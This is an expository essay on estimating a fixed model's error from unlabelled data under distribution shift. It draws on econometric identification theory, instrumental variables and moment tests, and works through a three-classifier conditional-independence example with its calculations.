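# Estimating a model's error under distribution shift from partial structural assumptions

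## What does it take to estimate a model's error without labels?

Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating a fixed model's error on unlabelled data. For example, a team may train a classifier on labelled examples, test it on others from the same collection, and then use it at another hospital, in another year or on another kind of customer. The correct answers for the new data may come late or never. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives medical diagnosis and credit scoring as typical cases, because the model predicts a future outcome and no label exists yet when someone wants to check the prediction.

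A model $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a guess $f(x)$ at the label $y$. A loss function scores each guess; the simplest, 0/1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The labelled data come from the source distribution, and the model is deployed on the target distribution, where labels are missing. The model's risk on a distribution is its expected loss there, which under 0/1 loss is its error rate. On the source, we can estimate the risk by counting mistakes. On the target, we have only the inputs and the model's outputs, and the problem is to work out what we can infer about the risk from them.

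### Two worlds with the same inputs

Without further assumptions, a model's predictions on unlabeled data give no information about its error. Suppose a classifier predicts that 700 of 1,000 target items are positive and 300 are negative. These predictions are compatible with any set of true labels and with its exact opposite. If the classifier's error rate is e under one set, it is 1 − e under the other.

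| World | Positive calls: right | Positive calls: wrong | Negative calls: right | Negative calls: wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 675 | 25 | 225 | 75 | 0.1 |
| B | 25 | 675 | 75 | 225 | 0.9 |

An analyst without labels cannot distinguish the two worlds, because the inputs, the model's outputs, its confidence scores and its rate of agreement with any second model are the same in both. A million more unlabeled items would not help, since the same flip works on them. For any rate $r$ between 0 and 1, not just 0.1 and 0.9, there is a world in which each label contradicts the model's output with probability $r$, and the inputs fit that world equally well.

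Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, give a simple example of the flip, in which a model learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and the two labels are swapped at test time. No number of unlabelled images can reveal the swap. Milder versions, in which the labels change only in one region of the inputs, are more plausible and equally undetectable without labels.

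Labelled source data alone do not determine the target error, because without a further assumption nothing connects the source's labels to the target's. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. They construct two target distributions that share the same labelled source and the same target inputs but require different thresholds. Any method that is reliable on both without target labels must return needlessly large sets on one of them. The result applies to unrestricted shift and does not rule out guarantees when an assumption links source and target.

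The obvious warning signs also need such an assumption. A model's average confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy as long as the data distribution stays the same. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that under shift, confidence can diverge from accuracy, and agreement between models can rise while their predictions are consistently wrong.

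### Identification and the assumptions that provide it

Econometricians call a quantity identified if the observable distribution, together with the assumptions, allows only one value for it. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks whether someone who knew the whole population behind the data would also know the unknown quantity. This question comes before any statistics because it assumes unlimited data. For example, suppose someone steps on a bathroom scale thousands of times and the readings average 70 kg, but the scale may be off by a constant amount. The readings give a very precise estimate of the sum of the true weight and the offset, but they don't identify the weight.

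If the manufacturer guarantees an offset of at most 2 kg either way, the weight lies between 68 and 72 kg. This is partial identification, where the data and assumptions allow a set of values, called the identified set. Further weighings will not shrink this set. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, likewise distinguishes statistical imprecision, which a larger sample reduces, from identification problems, which persist at any sample size. Manski adds that weak assumptions generally give bounds instead of exact answers, and that many researchers prefer an exact answer even when its foundations are fragile.

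A moment condition is an equation that sets the expectation of some function of the data and the unknowns to zero. For the scale, it could be that the error, the reading minus the true weight, has an expected value of zero, which gives a weight of 70 kg. The errors can still be large or small, symmetric or lopsided, and they need not follow a bell curve.

Weighing many people on two scales illustrates conditional independence. The two readings rise and fall together because heavier people get higher readings on both. But among people of the same weight, knowing that the first scale reads too high may not help predict the second scale's reading, in which case the readings are conditionally independent given the weight. If both scales stand on the same soft carpet, their errors share a cause and the readings are no longer conditionally independent. With classifiers, the true label takes the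 place of the weight.

An instrument is a variable that changes the quantity of interest but is unrelated to the error. Suppose we suspect that the scale exaggerates every kilogram. We toss a coin to decide who carries a 10 kg rucksack onto it. The toss changes the load but is unrelated to the scale's faults, so if the carriers' readings average 11 kg more than the others', the scale overstates each added kilogram by a tenth. Economists first used the idea to separate supply curves from demand curves, and Lewbel traces that use to an appendix in a 1928 book by Philip Wright.

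### The problem as Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian posed it

Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, gave the estimation problem its present form. They treat one or more predictors as black boxes, without knowing how they were trained, and estimate each one's risk from unlabelled data. One of their motivating examples is a set of hospitals that each train a diagnostic classifier on private records and release only the classifier. The public can run these classifiers on new patients but has no diagnoses to compare with the results. It may, however, know how common the disease is. The method assumes that this prevalence, the share of items whose true label is positive, is available from an outside source.

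For one binary classifier the calculation fits on a line. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence and $q$ for the share of items that the classifier calls negative. Assume also that it is right equally often on truly positive and on truly negative items, with probability $a$. Negative calls come from mistakes on positives and correct answers on negatives:

$$q = \pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{\pi - q}{2\pi - 1}.$$

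In the example above, $q$ is 0.3. If the prevalence is 0.75, the accuracy is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 and the error is 0.1, as in world A. If the prevalence is 0.25, the accuracy is 0.1 and the error is 0.9, as in world B. We can tell these worlds apart using one number from outside the data, the prevalence, together with an assumption about the errors.

The method fails at a prevalence of one half. The formula's denominator is then zero, because a classifier with equal error rates calls half the items negative whatever its error. When the prevalence is close to one half, small mistakes in it cause large mistakes in the estimated error. An analyst in world A who believes the prevalence is 0.70 instead of 0.75 estimates an error of exactly zero, while one who believes it is 0.80 estimates about 0.17. In their simulations, Donmez and colleagues also found that guessing a prevalence too near one half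 harms the estimate more than guessing one too far from it.

Equal accuracy on both classes is a strong assumption, because a classifier's sensitivity (the probability that it is right on a truly positive item) usually differs from its specificity (the same for truly negative items). Without that assumption, we know only that world A has 750 positive items and that the classifier called 700 items positive, so it had 50 more missed positives than false alarms. There are 250 negatives, so there could be anywhere from 0 to 250 false alarms, and the error lies between 0.05 and 0.55. With no assumptions, any error was possible. Adding the prevalence narrowed the range to this interval, and adding equal accuracy narrowed it to a point. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this order in general, starting from what the data alone allow and then reporting how much each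 added assumption shrinks the set.

Donmez and colleagues prove that one population is not enough to identify the risk when sensitivity and specificity differ, and they propose adding a second population with a different known prevalence. Suppose a second hospital has a prevalence of 0.25 and the same classifier calls 30 percent of its patients positive. Each hospital gives one linear equation in the two unknowns, and the only solution is a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. This requires a new assumption, that the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals.

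Donmez and colleagues also tested the approach on real shifts. They trained classifiers on 300 Amazon reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and tested them on reviews of others. Using the training error as the estimate missed the true error by 0.22 to 0.30 on average, depending on the test domain. Estimating each classifier's error separately from unlabelled reviews missed it by 0.04 to 0.08. A joint estimate, which assumed that the classifiers err independently given the label, missed it by 0.08 to 0.10, and they attribute this worse result to the assumption failing. The two-population argument does not guarantee the separate estimates here, because the experiment allowed unequal error rates and prevalence was 0.75 in every domain.

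### Full models, partial models and no model

These methods fall between assuming nothing and specifying a full model. The two worlds show what happens when an analyst assumes nothing about how inputs and labels are related. A fully specified model is a probability law for everything in the data, such as every pixel of an image given its label, up to some parameters that the analyst fits. The analyst can then calculate the risk, but an error anywhere in the law can make the result wrong. A partially specified model makes assumptions about some features of the distribution and leaves the rest open. Steinhardt and Liang use a partially specified model because a loss that depends on predicted probabilities would otherwise require a model of how those probabilities vary, and if that model were wrong, the risk estimate would be wrong too. In Clement (2015), *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen*,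 Hansen, who received a Nobel Prize for the econometric version of the idea, says its appeal is that it lets a researcher "do something without having to do everything simultaneously".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) brought that tradition into the discussion of AI accidents. Its seventh section covers models given unfamiliar data, such as a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that transcribes noisy ones badly and with high confidence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues want a system that often performs well on the new distribution and detects when it doesn't.

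The standard remedy at the time was to assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable. Testing it would require labels from the target distribution, which are missing, so if it is false, the system fails silently. In their view, fully specified models of inputs and labels can rest on assumptions that are easier to test, but such models are fragile when the specification is wrong, and real data are often more complicated than the model family allows.

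They propose specifying only part of a model, since a complete one is probably out of reach. They illustrate this with linear regression. Let $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v$, where $w^*$ is a vector of unknown weights and $v$ is noise, and assume only that the noise averages zero at every value of $x$. This is enough to identify the weights, whatever the noise distribution, and the same weights still minimise squared error when the distribution of inputs changes. Amodei and colleagues describe the benefit as a weaker contract between a system and its users. The usual implicit contract is that a model works if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and seldom true. With a partially specified model, the two distributions need to match only in the parts the model specifies.

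Unsupervised risk estimation takes this further because it needs only a model of the errors, so it can succeed even where accurate prediction is hopeless. Suppose world A's classifier deteriorates on new data until it is right on only 55 percent of positives and 55 percent of negatives, with prevalence still at 0.75. It now calls 47.5 percent of items negative, and the formula gives an accuracy of 0.55, or an error of 0.45. Nobody could label the items reliably from the classifier's outputs, but the error estimate is still correct, and it is what someone needs to decide whether to switch the classifier off.

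*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, the target accuracy is identified only if the full relation between inputs and labels on the target is identified too. Estimating the error is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor, because a method that can measure the accuracy of every classifier has in effect recovered the labels. This doesn't contradict the calculation above, which makes an assumption about the errors of one classifier and recovers their rate without finding out which items they fall on. The paper also shows that no single method works for every kind of shift, so the calculation can be relied on only where its assumption about the errors holds.

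Amodei and colleagues had doubts about their own proposal. Econometricians had done most of the work on partially specified models, and machine learning researchers had done little. They also asked whether such models are inherently limited to simple situations or conservative predictions, or can scale to the complex situations in which people use machine learning. In the same year Steinhardt, one of those colleagues, proved with Liang that three conditionally independent parts of an input can be enough to recover the risk, even under a very large shift. Their theorem does not establish how often real inputs divide that way. A decade later, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that research on estimating performance without labels has relied mainly on strong assumptions about where the shift originates.

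## What does econometric theory say a moment condition can identify?

A moment condition identifies an unknown quantity when only one value of that quantity makes the expectation zero. Amodei and colleagues' regression relied on the moment condition that the noise averages zero at every input value. Econometricians developed much of the theory for data in which that condition is false.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much tutoring raises pupils' test scores. Let $x$ be the amount of tutoring, $y$ the score and $u$ everything else that affects the score, such as motivation. We measure each variable as a deviation from its average, and the truth is $y = 2x + u$, with var(x) = 1 and var(u) = 1. Motivated pupils seek out more tutoring, so cov(x,u) = 0.5. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, estimates the slope as

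$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{var}(x)} = \frac{2 \times 1 + 0.5}{1} = 2.5.$$

The extra 0.5 is the effect of motivation, and data on more pupils would not remove it.

Now suppose a lottery gives some pupils tutoring vouchers, and let $z$ record who won, scaled to have a variance of 1. Winners get more tutoring, so cov(z,x) = 0.5, but luck is unrelated to motivation, so cov(z,u) = 0. The voucher is an instrument, and it gives the right slope:

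$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,y)}{\mathrm{cov}(z,x)} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 + 0}{0.5} = 2.$$

Both calculations solve a moment condition. Least squares finds the $b$ at which $E[x(y-bx)] = 2.5 - b$ is zero, and the voucher calculation finds the $b$ at which $E[z(y-bx)] = 1 - 0.5b$ is zero. Each equation has exactly one solution, 2.5 for the first and 2 for the second, and we can't tell from these covariances that 2.5 is wrong. The researcher prefers 2 because tutoring can depend on motivation but a fair lottery cannot. If the assumption behind a moment condition is false, the condition still determines a number, and a large sample will estimate that number very precisely.

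The instrument calculation uses only a few averages. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, point out that conclusions from selected expected values can differ from those from the full distribution. Assuming that $u$ also follows a bell curve would add information, but that assumption could be wrong.

### The generalised method of moments

Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, gave the general theory. Let $W$ be everything the researcher observes about one item and $b$ the list of $k$ unknowns. The researcher writes down $m$ functions of the two, collected in a vector $g(W,b)$, and assumes that at the true $b$

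$$E[g(W,b)] = 0.$$

In the voucher example $g$ has one component, $z(y-bx)$. Nobody can observe the expectation, so the researcher replaces it with the sample average

$$\bar g_n(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(W_i,b).$$

The researcher can usually find a $b$ that makes this average exactly zero when there are as many conditions as unknowns, but sampling noise almost always prevents this when there are more. Suppose the researcher adds a second instrument, $w$, which measures how close a pupil lives to a tutoring centre. It has variance 1, is uncorrelated with the voucher and with $u$, and has cov(w,x) = 0.25. In a sample of 1,000 pupils, the instruments' covariances with tutoring are exactly 0.5 and 0.25, but cov(z,y) is 1.02 instead of 1, and cov(w,y) is 0.46 instead of 0.5. The voucher alone then gives a slope of 2.04, and $w$ alone gives 1.84.

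The generalised method of moments takes the $b$ that brings all the averages as close to zero as possible. It minimises

$$Q_n(b) = \bar g_n(b)'\,A\,\bar g_n(b),$$

where $A$ is a matrix of weights. With equal weights the criterion is $(1.02-0.5b)^2 + (0.46-0.25b)^2$, and its minimum is at $b = 2.00$. This is an average of 2.04 and 1.84 in which the voucher counts four times as much, because it moves tutoring twice as strongly and the criterion squares the difference.

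Any sensible weights give the right answer in a large enough sample, but some give a noisier estimate than others. Hansen shows that the best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix of the moment functions, so that noisy conditions count for less and conditions with shared noise are not counted twice. The covariance matrix depends on the unknown $b$. Newey (2007), in *Generalized Method of Moments*, describes the usual solution, which is to estimate $b$ with provisional weights, compute the matrix from the residuals, and estimate $b$ again. If the noise is equally variable for all pupils, equal weights are already best here, and the standard error is about 0.057, compared with 0.063 for the voucher alone.

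Hansen's theory does not require a specified distribution for the noise, which can be correlated over time and vary in size between observations. Hansen acknowledges that this generality may make the estimates less precise. The theory assumes that the data are stationary, meaning that their distribution does not change over time. Under distribution shift, a moment condition that held on the source therefore helps only if it also holds on the target.

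Newey's notes describe a well-known application by Hansen and Singleton from the same year. In economic theory, investors who plan well weigh an asset's return against the value they place on consumption now and later. This gives an equation whose residual should be unpredictable from anything the investors already knew, so the product of the residual and any past variable should average zero. Hansen and Singleton used lagged consumption and returns as the past variables and estimated investors' attitude to risk from monthly data, without modelling the rest of the economy.

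### When the solution is unique

The theory needs the expectation to be zero at the true $b$ and nowhere else. This requires at least as many conditions as unknowns, but the conditions must also carry separate information. Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives $E[\partial g/\partial b]$, with one row per condition and one column per unknown. If the conditions are linear in $b$, the solution is unique exactly when

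$$\mathrm{rank}(G) = k.$$

For the voucher, $G$ is the single number −0.5, the negative of the covariance between the voucher and tutoring. If the voucher had no effect on tutoring, $G$ would be zero and every slope would satisfy the condition equally well.

The same rule applies to the calculations of Donmez and colleagues. Their equation for a classifier with equal accuracy $a$ on both classes is a moment condition, $q - \pi + (2\pi-1)a = 0$, where $q$ is the share of negative calls and $\pi$ the prevalence. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $2\pi - 1$, which is zero at a prevalence of one half, where their method fails. For the two hospitals, the determinant of the pair of equations is, up to sign, the difference between their prevalences. If the prevalences were equal, the determinant would be zero and the two equations would be the same.

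Identification is harder to establish when the moment condition is nonlinear. Suppose $E[g] = (b-2)(b-5)$ and the true value of $b$ is 2. The derivative is non-zero at 2, so no other solution to $E[g] = 0$ lies nearby, but 5 is also a solution. *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a reference chapter on this theory, compares the problem to proving that a system of nonlinear equations has only one root, for which few general results exist. Researchers therefore often just assume identification. The chapter accepts this but advises them to show that the assumption can hold in at least some special case.

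A unique solution can still be hard to estimate. The condition $(b-2)^2 = 0$ has only one root, but its derivative there is zero, so an error of 0.0001 in the average moves the estimate by 0.01. Halving the error in $b$ would take sixteen times as much data, instead of the usual four. *Identification and Lack of Identification* (Sargan, 1983) studies econometric models that are identified but whose estimates do not follow the usual bell curve in large samples. Standard confidence intervals can be wrong for such models.

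### Limited-information maximum likelihood and Sargan's instruments

Economists were combining surplus conditions long before Hansen's paper. *Estimation of the Parameters of a Single Equation in a Complete System* (Anderson and Rubin, 1949) estimates one equation of a larger economic system, given that some of its coefficients are zero. A variable that has a zero coefficient in this equation but appears elsewhere in the system serves as an instrument. The method is now called limited-information maximum likelihood because it uses only the restrictions on that one equation.

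For each candidate slope $b$, the method computes the share of the variation in the residuals $y - bx$ that the instruments explain. At the true slope the residual is $u$, which valid instruments cannot explain, so the estimate is the slope with the smallest share. In the sample of 1,000 pupils, that slope is 1.997, where the share is about 0.2 percent.

Anderson and Rubin derived the method by assuming that the disturbances are normally distributed. A year later, in *The Asymptotic Properties of Estimates of the Parameters of a Single Equation*, they proved that the large-sample results hold without that assumption, so the estimator's main guarantees need only part of the fully specified model used to derive it.

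*The Estimation of Economic Relationships using Instrumental Variables* (Sargan, 1958) covers the case in which a researcher has more instruments than necessary. Hansen credits Sargan with forming as many weighted combinations of the moment conditions as there are unknowns, choosing the best weights, and using what is left over as a test.

Newey shows that adding instruments, and therefore moment conditions, can improve but not reduce precision in very large samples, but that in finite samples the bias of the two-step estimate grows in proportion to the number of conditions. Limited-information maximum likelihood avoids this source of bias when the noise has the same variance across observations.

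### What surplus conditions can test

If all the moment conditions are true, the leftover averages at the estimate should differ from zero only through sampling noise. The Sargan–Hansen test checks this by multiplying the minimised criterion, computed with the best weights, by the sample size. When the conditions hold, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with $m - k$ degrees of freedom. In the tutoring sample, the leftovers are 0.02 for the voucher and −0.04 for the distance. Their squares sum to 0.002, so with 1,000 pupils the statistic is 2.0, below the usual 5 percent cutoff of 3.84. With 2,500 pupils, the same leftovers would give 5.0, and the researcher would reject the conditions.

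When there are exactly as many conditions as unknowns, the estimates satisfy every condition exactly by construction, so there is nothing to test. Least squares satisfies its own moment condition exactly at 2.5, so no such test can detect the mistake. When there are more conditions than unknowns, the test checks only whether the conditions are consistent with each other. The table shows three cases, ignoring sampling noise.

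| cov(z,u) | cov(w,u) | Slope from voucher | Slope from distance | Combined slope | Statistic for 1,000 pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | about 12.5 |

When the two covariances with $u$ are 0.10 and 0.05, both instruments are invalid but give the same wrong slope, so the test cannot detect the problem with any amount of data. When the covariances are 0.05 and −0.10, the two errors cancel and the combined estimate is correct, but the test still rejects decisively.

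Newey (1985), in *Generalized method of moments specification testing*, proved that any test built on a finite set of moment conditions has such blind spots, where its chance of detecting a violation does not approach one as the sample grows. Kiviet and Kripfganz (2021), in *Instrument approval by the Sargan test and its consequences for coefficient estimation*, show that with two instruments and one slope, the Sargan test has no power when the ratio of invalidity to strength is the same for both instruments. In the table's undetected case, this ratio is 0.2 for both the voucher (0.10/0.5) and the distance (0.05/0.25).

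An exact match of ratios need not be a coincidence, because instruments often share a flaw. If motivated families both apply for vouchers and move closer to tutoring centres, both instruments err in the same direction. Kiviet and Kripfganz also found that the test has low power when the ratios don't match exactly. They simulated samples of 250 observations with one valid instrument and one whose correlation with the error was 0.1. At the 5 percent level, the test detected the problem at most 30 percent of the time, while the resulting slope estimates were badly biased. They suggest that researchers accept instruments only when the test's p-value is above 50 percent or even higher, because approving invalid instruments is the worse mistake. This would help in the simulated cases but not when the ratios match exactly.

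Sueishi (2022), in *A Misuse of Specification Tests*, objects more generally that, for small violations and an efficient estimator, the test detects only the part of a violation that does not bias the estimate. In the tutoring example, violations in the proportion 0.10 to 0.05 bias the estimate but leave the statistic at zero, while violations in the proportion 0.05 to −0.10 raise the statistic but cause no bias. Most real violations have both parts, so a rejection is still evidence that an assumption is false, but a pass is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

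A third hospital with a known prevalence would supply a surplus condition for Donmez and colleagues' classifier. If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 everywhere and the third hospital's prevalence is 0.5, the classifier should label half of that hospital's patients positive. If it labels 60 percent positive, at least one assumption is false, though the test would not show which.

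### Weak instruments

Suppose the voucher also pays for a few books, so that it affects scores slightly without any tutoring, and cov(z,u) is 0.01 instead of zero. The error in the slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,u)}{\mathrm{cov}(z,x)}.$$

When cov(z,x) is 0.5, the error is 0.02 and the researcher gets 2.02. If few winners use their vouchers and cov(z,x) is only 0.01, the error is 1.0 and the researcher gets 3.0, which is further from the truth than the 2.5 from least squares. A larger sample does not reduce this error, because it is an error in the population.

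A weak instrument makes an estimate unreliable even when the instrument is valid. With 1,000 pupils, the sampling error in cov(z,x) is about 0.03, three times the true value of 0.01, so the researcher divides by a number that may well have the wrong sign. This is called weak identification, where the rank condition only barely holds. Donmez and colleagues' formula has the same problem when prevalence is near one half. At a prevalence of 0.505, an error of 0.01 in the share of negative calls changes the estimated accuracy by 1.0.

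The reported standard error may not show that an estimate is unreliable. *A New Perspective on Weak Instruments* (2021) shows that the usual significance test for two-stage least squares, the most common way to combine instruments, is much more likely to give a significant result in samples where the estimate is closer to the biased least-squares estimate. This happens even with fairly strong instruments and large samples. Weak identification also turned out to be a problem in Hansen and Singleton's study of investors. Newey notes that the study's test of surplus conditions gave a marginal rejection, and that Stock and Wright later found weak identification in the same kind of model.

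Anderson and Rubin's 1949 paper already contained a remedy. Instead of estimating the slope and attaching a margin of error, the researcher tries each candidate $b$ in turn and asks whether the instrument is correlated with $y - bx$. With one instrument and $n$ observations, the statistic is

$$AR(b) = \frac{n\,\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i(y_i-bx_i)\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^2(y_i-bx_i)^2}.$$

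The confidence set contains every $b$ with a statistic below 3.84. At the true slope the residual is $u$, so the test is valid however weakly $z$ is related to $x$, and it doesn't require dividing by cov(z,x). With 1,000 pupils and sample covariances equal to their true values, the strong voucher gives a set from about 1.87 to 2.12. The weak voucher gives the entire number line, whereas the conventional formula would give an interval from about −4.2 to 8.2, wrongly suggesting that the data rule out a slope of 10.

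One extension of the test, *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning* (2026), applies it to clustered observations after machine-learning models have adjusted for other variables.

Each added instrument raises the test's degrees of freedom and may enlarge the confidence set, as *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) shows. With several instruments, the test also checks whether they are consistent with the same slope, as *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024) explains. A very small confidence set can therefore mean that the instruments conflict and few slopes satisfy them all, not that the estimate is precise. Like any method that assumes cov(z,u) = 0, the test gives misleading answers when that assumption is false. *Plausibly Exogenous*, by Conley, Hansen and Rossi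 (2012), addresses this problem.

### Moment conditions that are slightly false

Conley, Hansen and Rossi let the instrument have a small direct effect on the outcome and ask the researcher to say how large it could be. If the researcher assumes only that cov(z,u) lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the slope is between 1.98 and 2.02 with the strong voucher and between 1 and 3 with the weak one. The researcher then has to widen these intervals to account for sampling error. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) develops a test that is robust to weak instruments and allows them to affect the outcome directly.

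For several conditions, a formula shows how much each one matters. If the moment functions really average $c$ instead of zero, and $c$ is small, the estimate is off by approximately

$$-(G'AG)^{-1}G'A\,c.$$

With the voucher and the distance together, this comes to 1.6 × cov(z,u) + 0.8 × cov(w,u). A violation by the voucher shifts the estimate twice as much as an equal violation by the distance, because the estimate depends more on the voucher. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, propose that researchers publish these multipliers so that readers who doubt a condition can work out the consequences. Armstrong and Kolesár (2021) construct confidence intervals that allow for the possible bias. Sueishi recommends methods of this kind over testing the conditions and then proceeding as if they were true.

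These methods still need a limit on the violation, and the data often cannot supply one. Kiviet and Kripfganz describe an alternative that drops the instrument and limits how strongly tutoring and motivation are related. The least-squares slope is 2.5, so if cov(x,u) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the true slope lies between 1.9 and 2.1. Which assumption is easier to defend depends on what the researcher knows about vouchers and pupils.

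### Observed outcomes and missing labels

All of these calculations used the test scores, $y$. Without them, the researcher could still compute cov(z,x) = 0.5, but not cov(z,y), and every slope would fit the remaining data. Someone evaluating a deployed model also lacks $y$.

The evaluator could write down a moment condition for the risk $R$ immediately:

$$E[\ell(f(x),y) - R] = 0,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. It has one unknown, a derivative of −1 and no weakness at all, and with labels its solution is simply the average loss. Without labels the evaluator cannot compute the sample average, so the condition is true but unusable. The evaluator needs conditions that involve only inputs, model outputs and outside information, like Donmez and colleagues' equation for the share of negative calls, and whose unknowns together determine the risk.

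The goals also differ: an econometrician wants to learn the slope, while an evaluator wants to know how large a fixed model's errors are. If the model uses a slope of 2.5, learning that the true slope is 2 isn't enough to determine the size of its errors, because that also depends on the noise.

The econometric theory of mismeasured variables is closer to the evaluator's problem, because the researcher never sees the true variable, only imperfect measurements of it. The two literatures share a history. Sargan's 1958 model allowed economic data to differ from the ideal variables through measurement error, and Pollock, in a survey of maximum-likelihood methods for systems of equations, observes that such equations are partly regressions and partly errors-in-variables equations. For a deployed classifier, the hidden variable is the true label, the classifier's output is an imperfect measurement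 of it, and the error rates measure how often that output is wrong.

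## How can three classifiers reveal their own error rates?

We can estimate how often each of three classifiers is wrong from their outputs, if their mistakes are independent given the true label. Any correlation between their outputs then comes from the label, and its strength depends on how accurate the classifiers are. One of the three can be the deployed model whose risk we want to know. The other two can be much less accurate, as long as their outputs carry some information about the label.

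Suppose three binary classifiers label the same 10,000 target items. The table counts the items with each combination of calls.

| Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Items | Truly positive (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 3,056 | 3,024 |
| + | + | − | 1,424 | 1,296 |
| + | − | + | 884 | 756 |
| + | − | − | 836 | 324 |
| − | + | + | 464 | 336 |
| − | + | − | 656 | 144 |
| − | − | + | 596 | 84 |
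| − | − | − | 2,084 | 36 |

The prevalence is 0.6, all three classifiers have a specificity of 0.8, and their sensitivities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The counts are exactly what these rates imply, without sampling noise. The evaluator sees every column except the last.

### Why two classifiers are not enough

Classifiers 1 and 2 disagree on 2,840 items. If classifier 1 is never wrong, classifier 2 is wrong on all 2,840 and has an error rate of 0.284. If classifier 2 is never wrong, classifier 1 has that error rate instead. Both possibilities fit the pair's counts exactly, as do the true error rates of 0.14 and 0.20. Conditional independence doesn't rule out either possibility, because a classifier that makes no mistakes has no errors that could be correlated with the other's.

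Two binary classifiers produce four combinations of predictions. Their frequencies sum to one, so they give only three equations for five unknowns: the prevalence and each classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Knowing the prevalence would still leave four unknowns, although a second population with a different prevalence can supply the missing equations. Steinhardt and Liang likewise note that two views are not enough to identify the risk exactly, though they think upper bounds are probably possible.

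A third classifier adds two unknowns but doubles the number of label combinations to eight, which gives seven equations for seven unknowns. The third classifier also lets the evaluator reject the idea that classifier 1 is perfect. If classifier 1 were perfect, classifiers 2 and 3 would be independent among the 6,200 items that classifier 1 labels positive, and about 2,847 of those items would get a positive label from both. The actual count is 3,056.

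### Solving for the error rates

Let $x_j$ be 1 when classifier $j$ calls an item positive and 0 when it doesn't, and let $m_j$ be the average of $x_j$. Write $q$ for the prevalence, $v = q(1-q)$, and $s_j$ and $t_j$ for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Then define

$$J_j = s_j + t_j - 1.$$

Statisticians call this the Youden index. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the label, and negative for one that is worse than chance.

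Classifier $j$ calls a share $s_j$ of the positive items positive, and a share $1-t_j$ of the negative items. The difference between these shares is $J_j$. The deviation $x_j - m_j$ therefore averages $(1-q)J_j$ on positive items and $-qJ_j$ on negative items. Conditional independence allows us to multiply the classifiers' averages within each class, so the covariance of two classifiers is

$$c_{jk} = q(1-q)^2J_jJ_k + (1-q)q^2J_jJ_k = v\,J_jJ_k.$$

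The average product of all three deviations, called the third central moment, is

$$T = q(1-q)^3J_1J_2J_3 - (1-q)q^3J_1J_2J_3 = v(1-2q)\,J_1J_2J_3.$$

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies these equations to three language models that judge whether an AI agent completed its task. It applies them separately to each group of runs that share features such as length, because a judge's error rates may vary with those features.

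To solve the equations, we first eliminate the Youden indices by computing

$$r = \frac{T^2}{c_{12}c_{13}c_{23}} = \frac{(1-2q)^2}{v} = \frac{1}{v} - 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1}{r+4}.$$

In the example, classifiers 1 and 2 both call 4,480 items positive, a share of 0.448. Their separate positive rates are 0.62 and 0.56, so their covariance is 0.448 − 0.62 × 0.56 = 0.1008. The other covariances are 0.084 for classifiers 1 and 3 and 0.072 for classifiers 2 and 3, and $T$ is −0.01008. These give $r$ = 0.1667 and $v$ = 0.24, so the prevalence is 0.4 or 0.6. If the classifiers are better than chance, a negative $T$ means $1-2q$ is negative, so the prevalence is 0.6.

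The Youden index of classifier 1 is then

$$J_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}c_{13}}{v\,c_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1008 \times 0.084}{0.24 \times 0.072}} = 0.7,$$

and the same formula with the indices exchanged gives 0.6 and 0.5 for the others. The positive rates supply the last three equations, $s_j = m_j + (1-q)J_j$ and $t_j = s_j$'s counterpart $1 - m_j + qJ_j$. The error rate is $q(1-s_j) + (1-q)(1-t_j)$.

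| | Positive rate | Youden index | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

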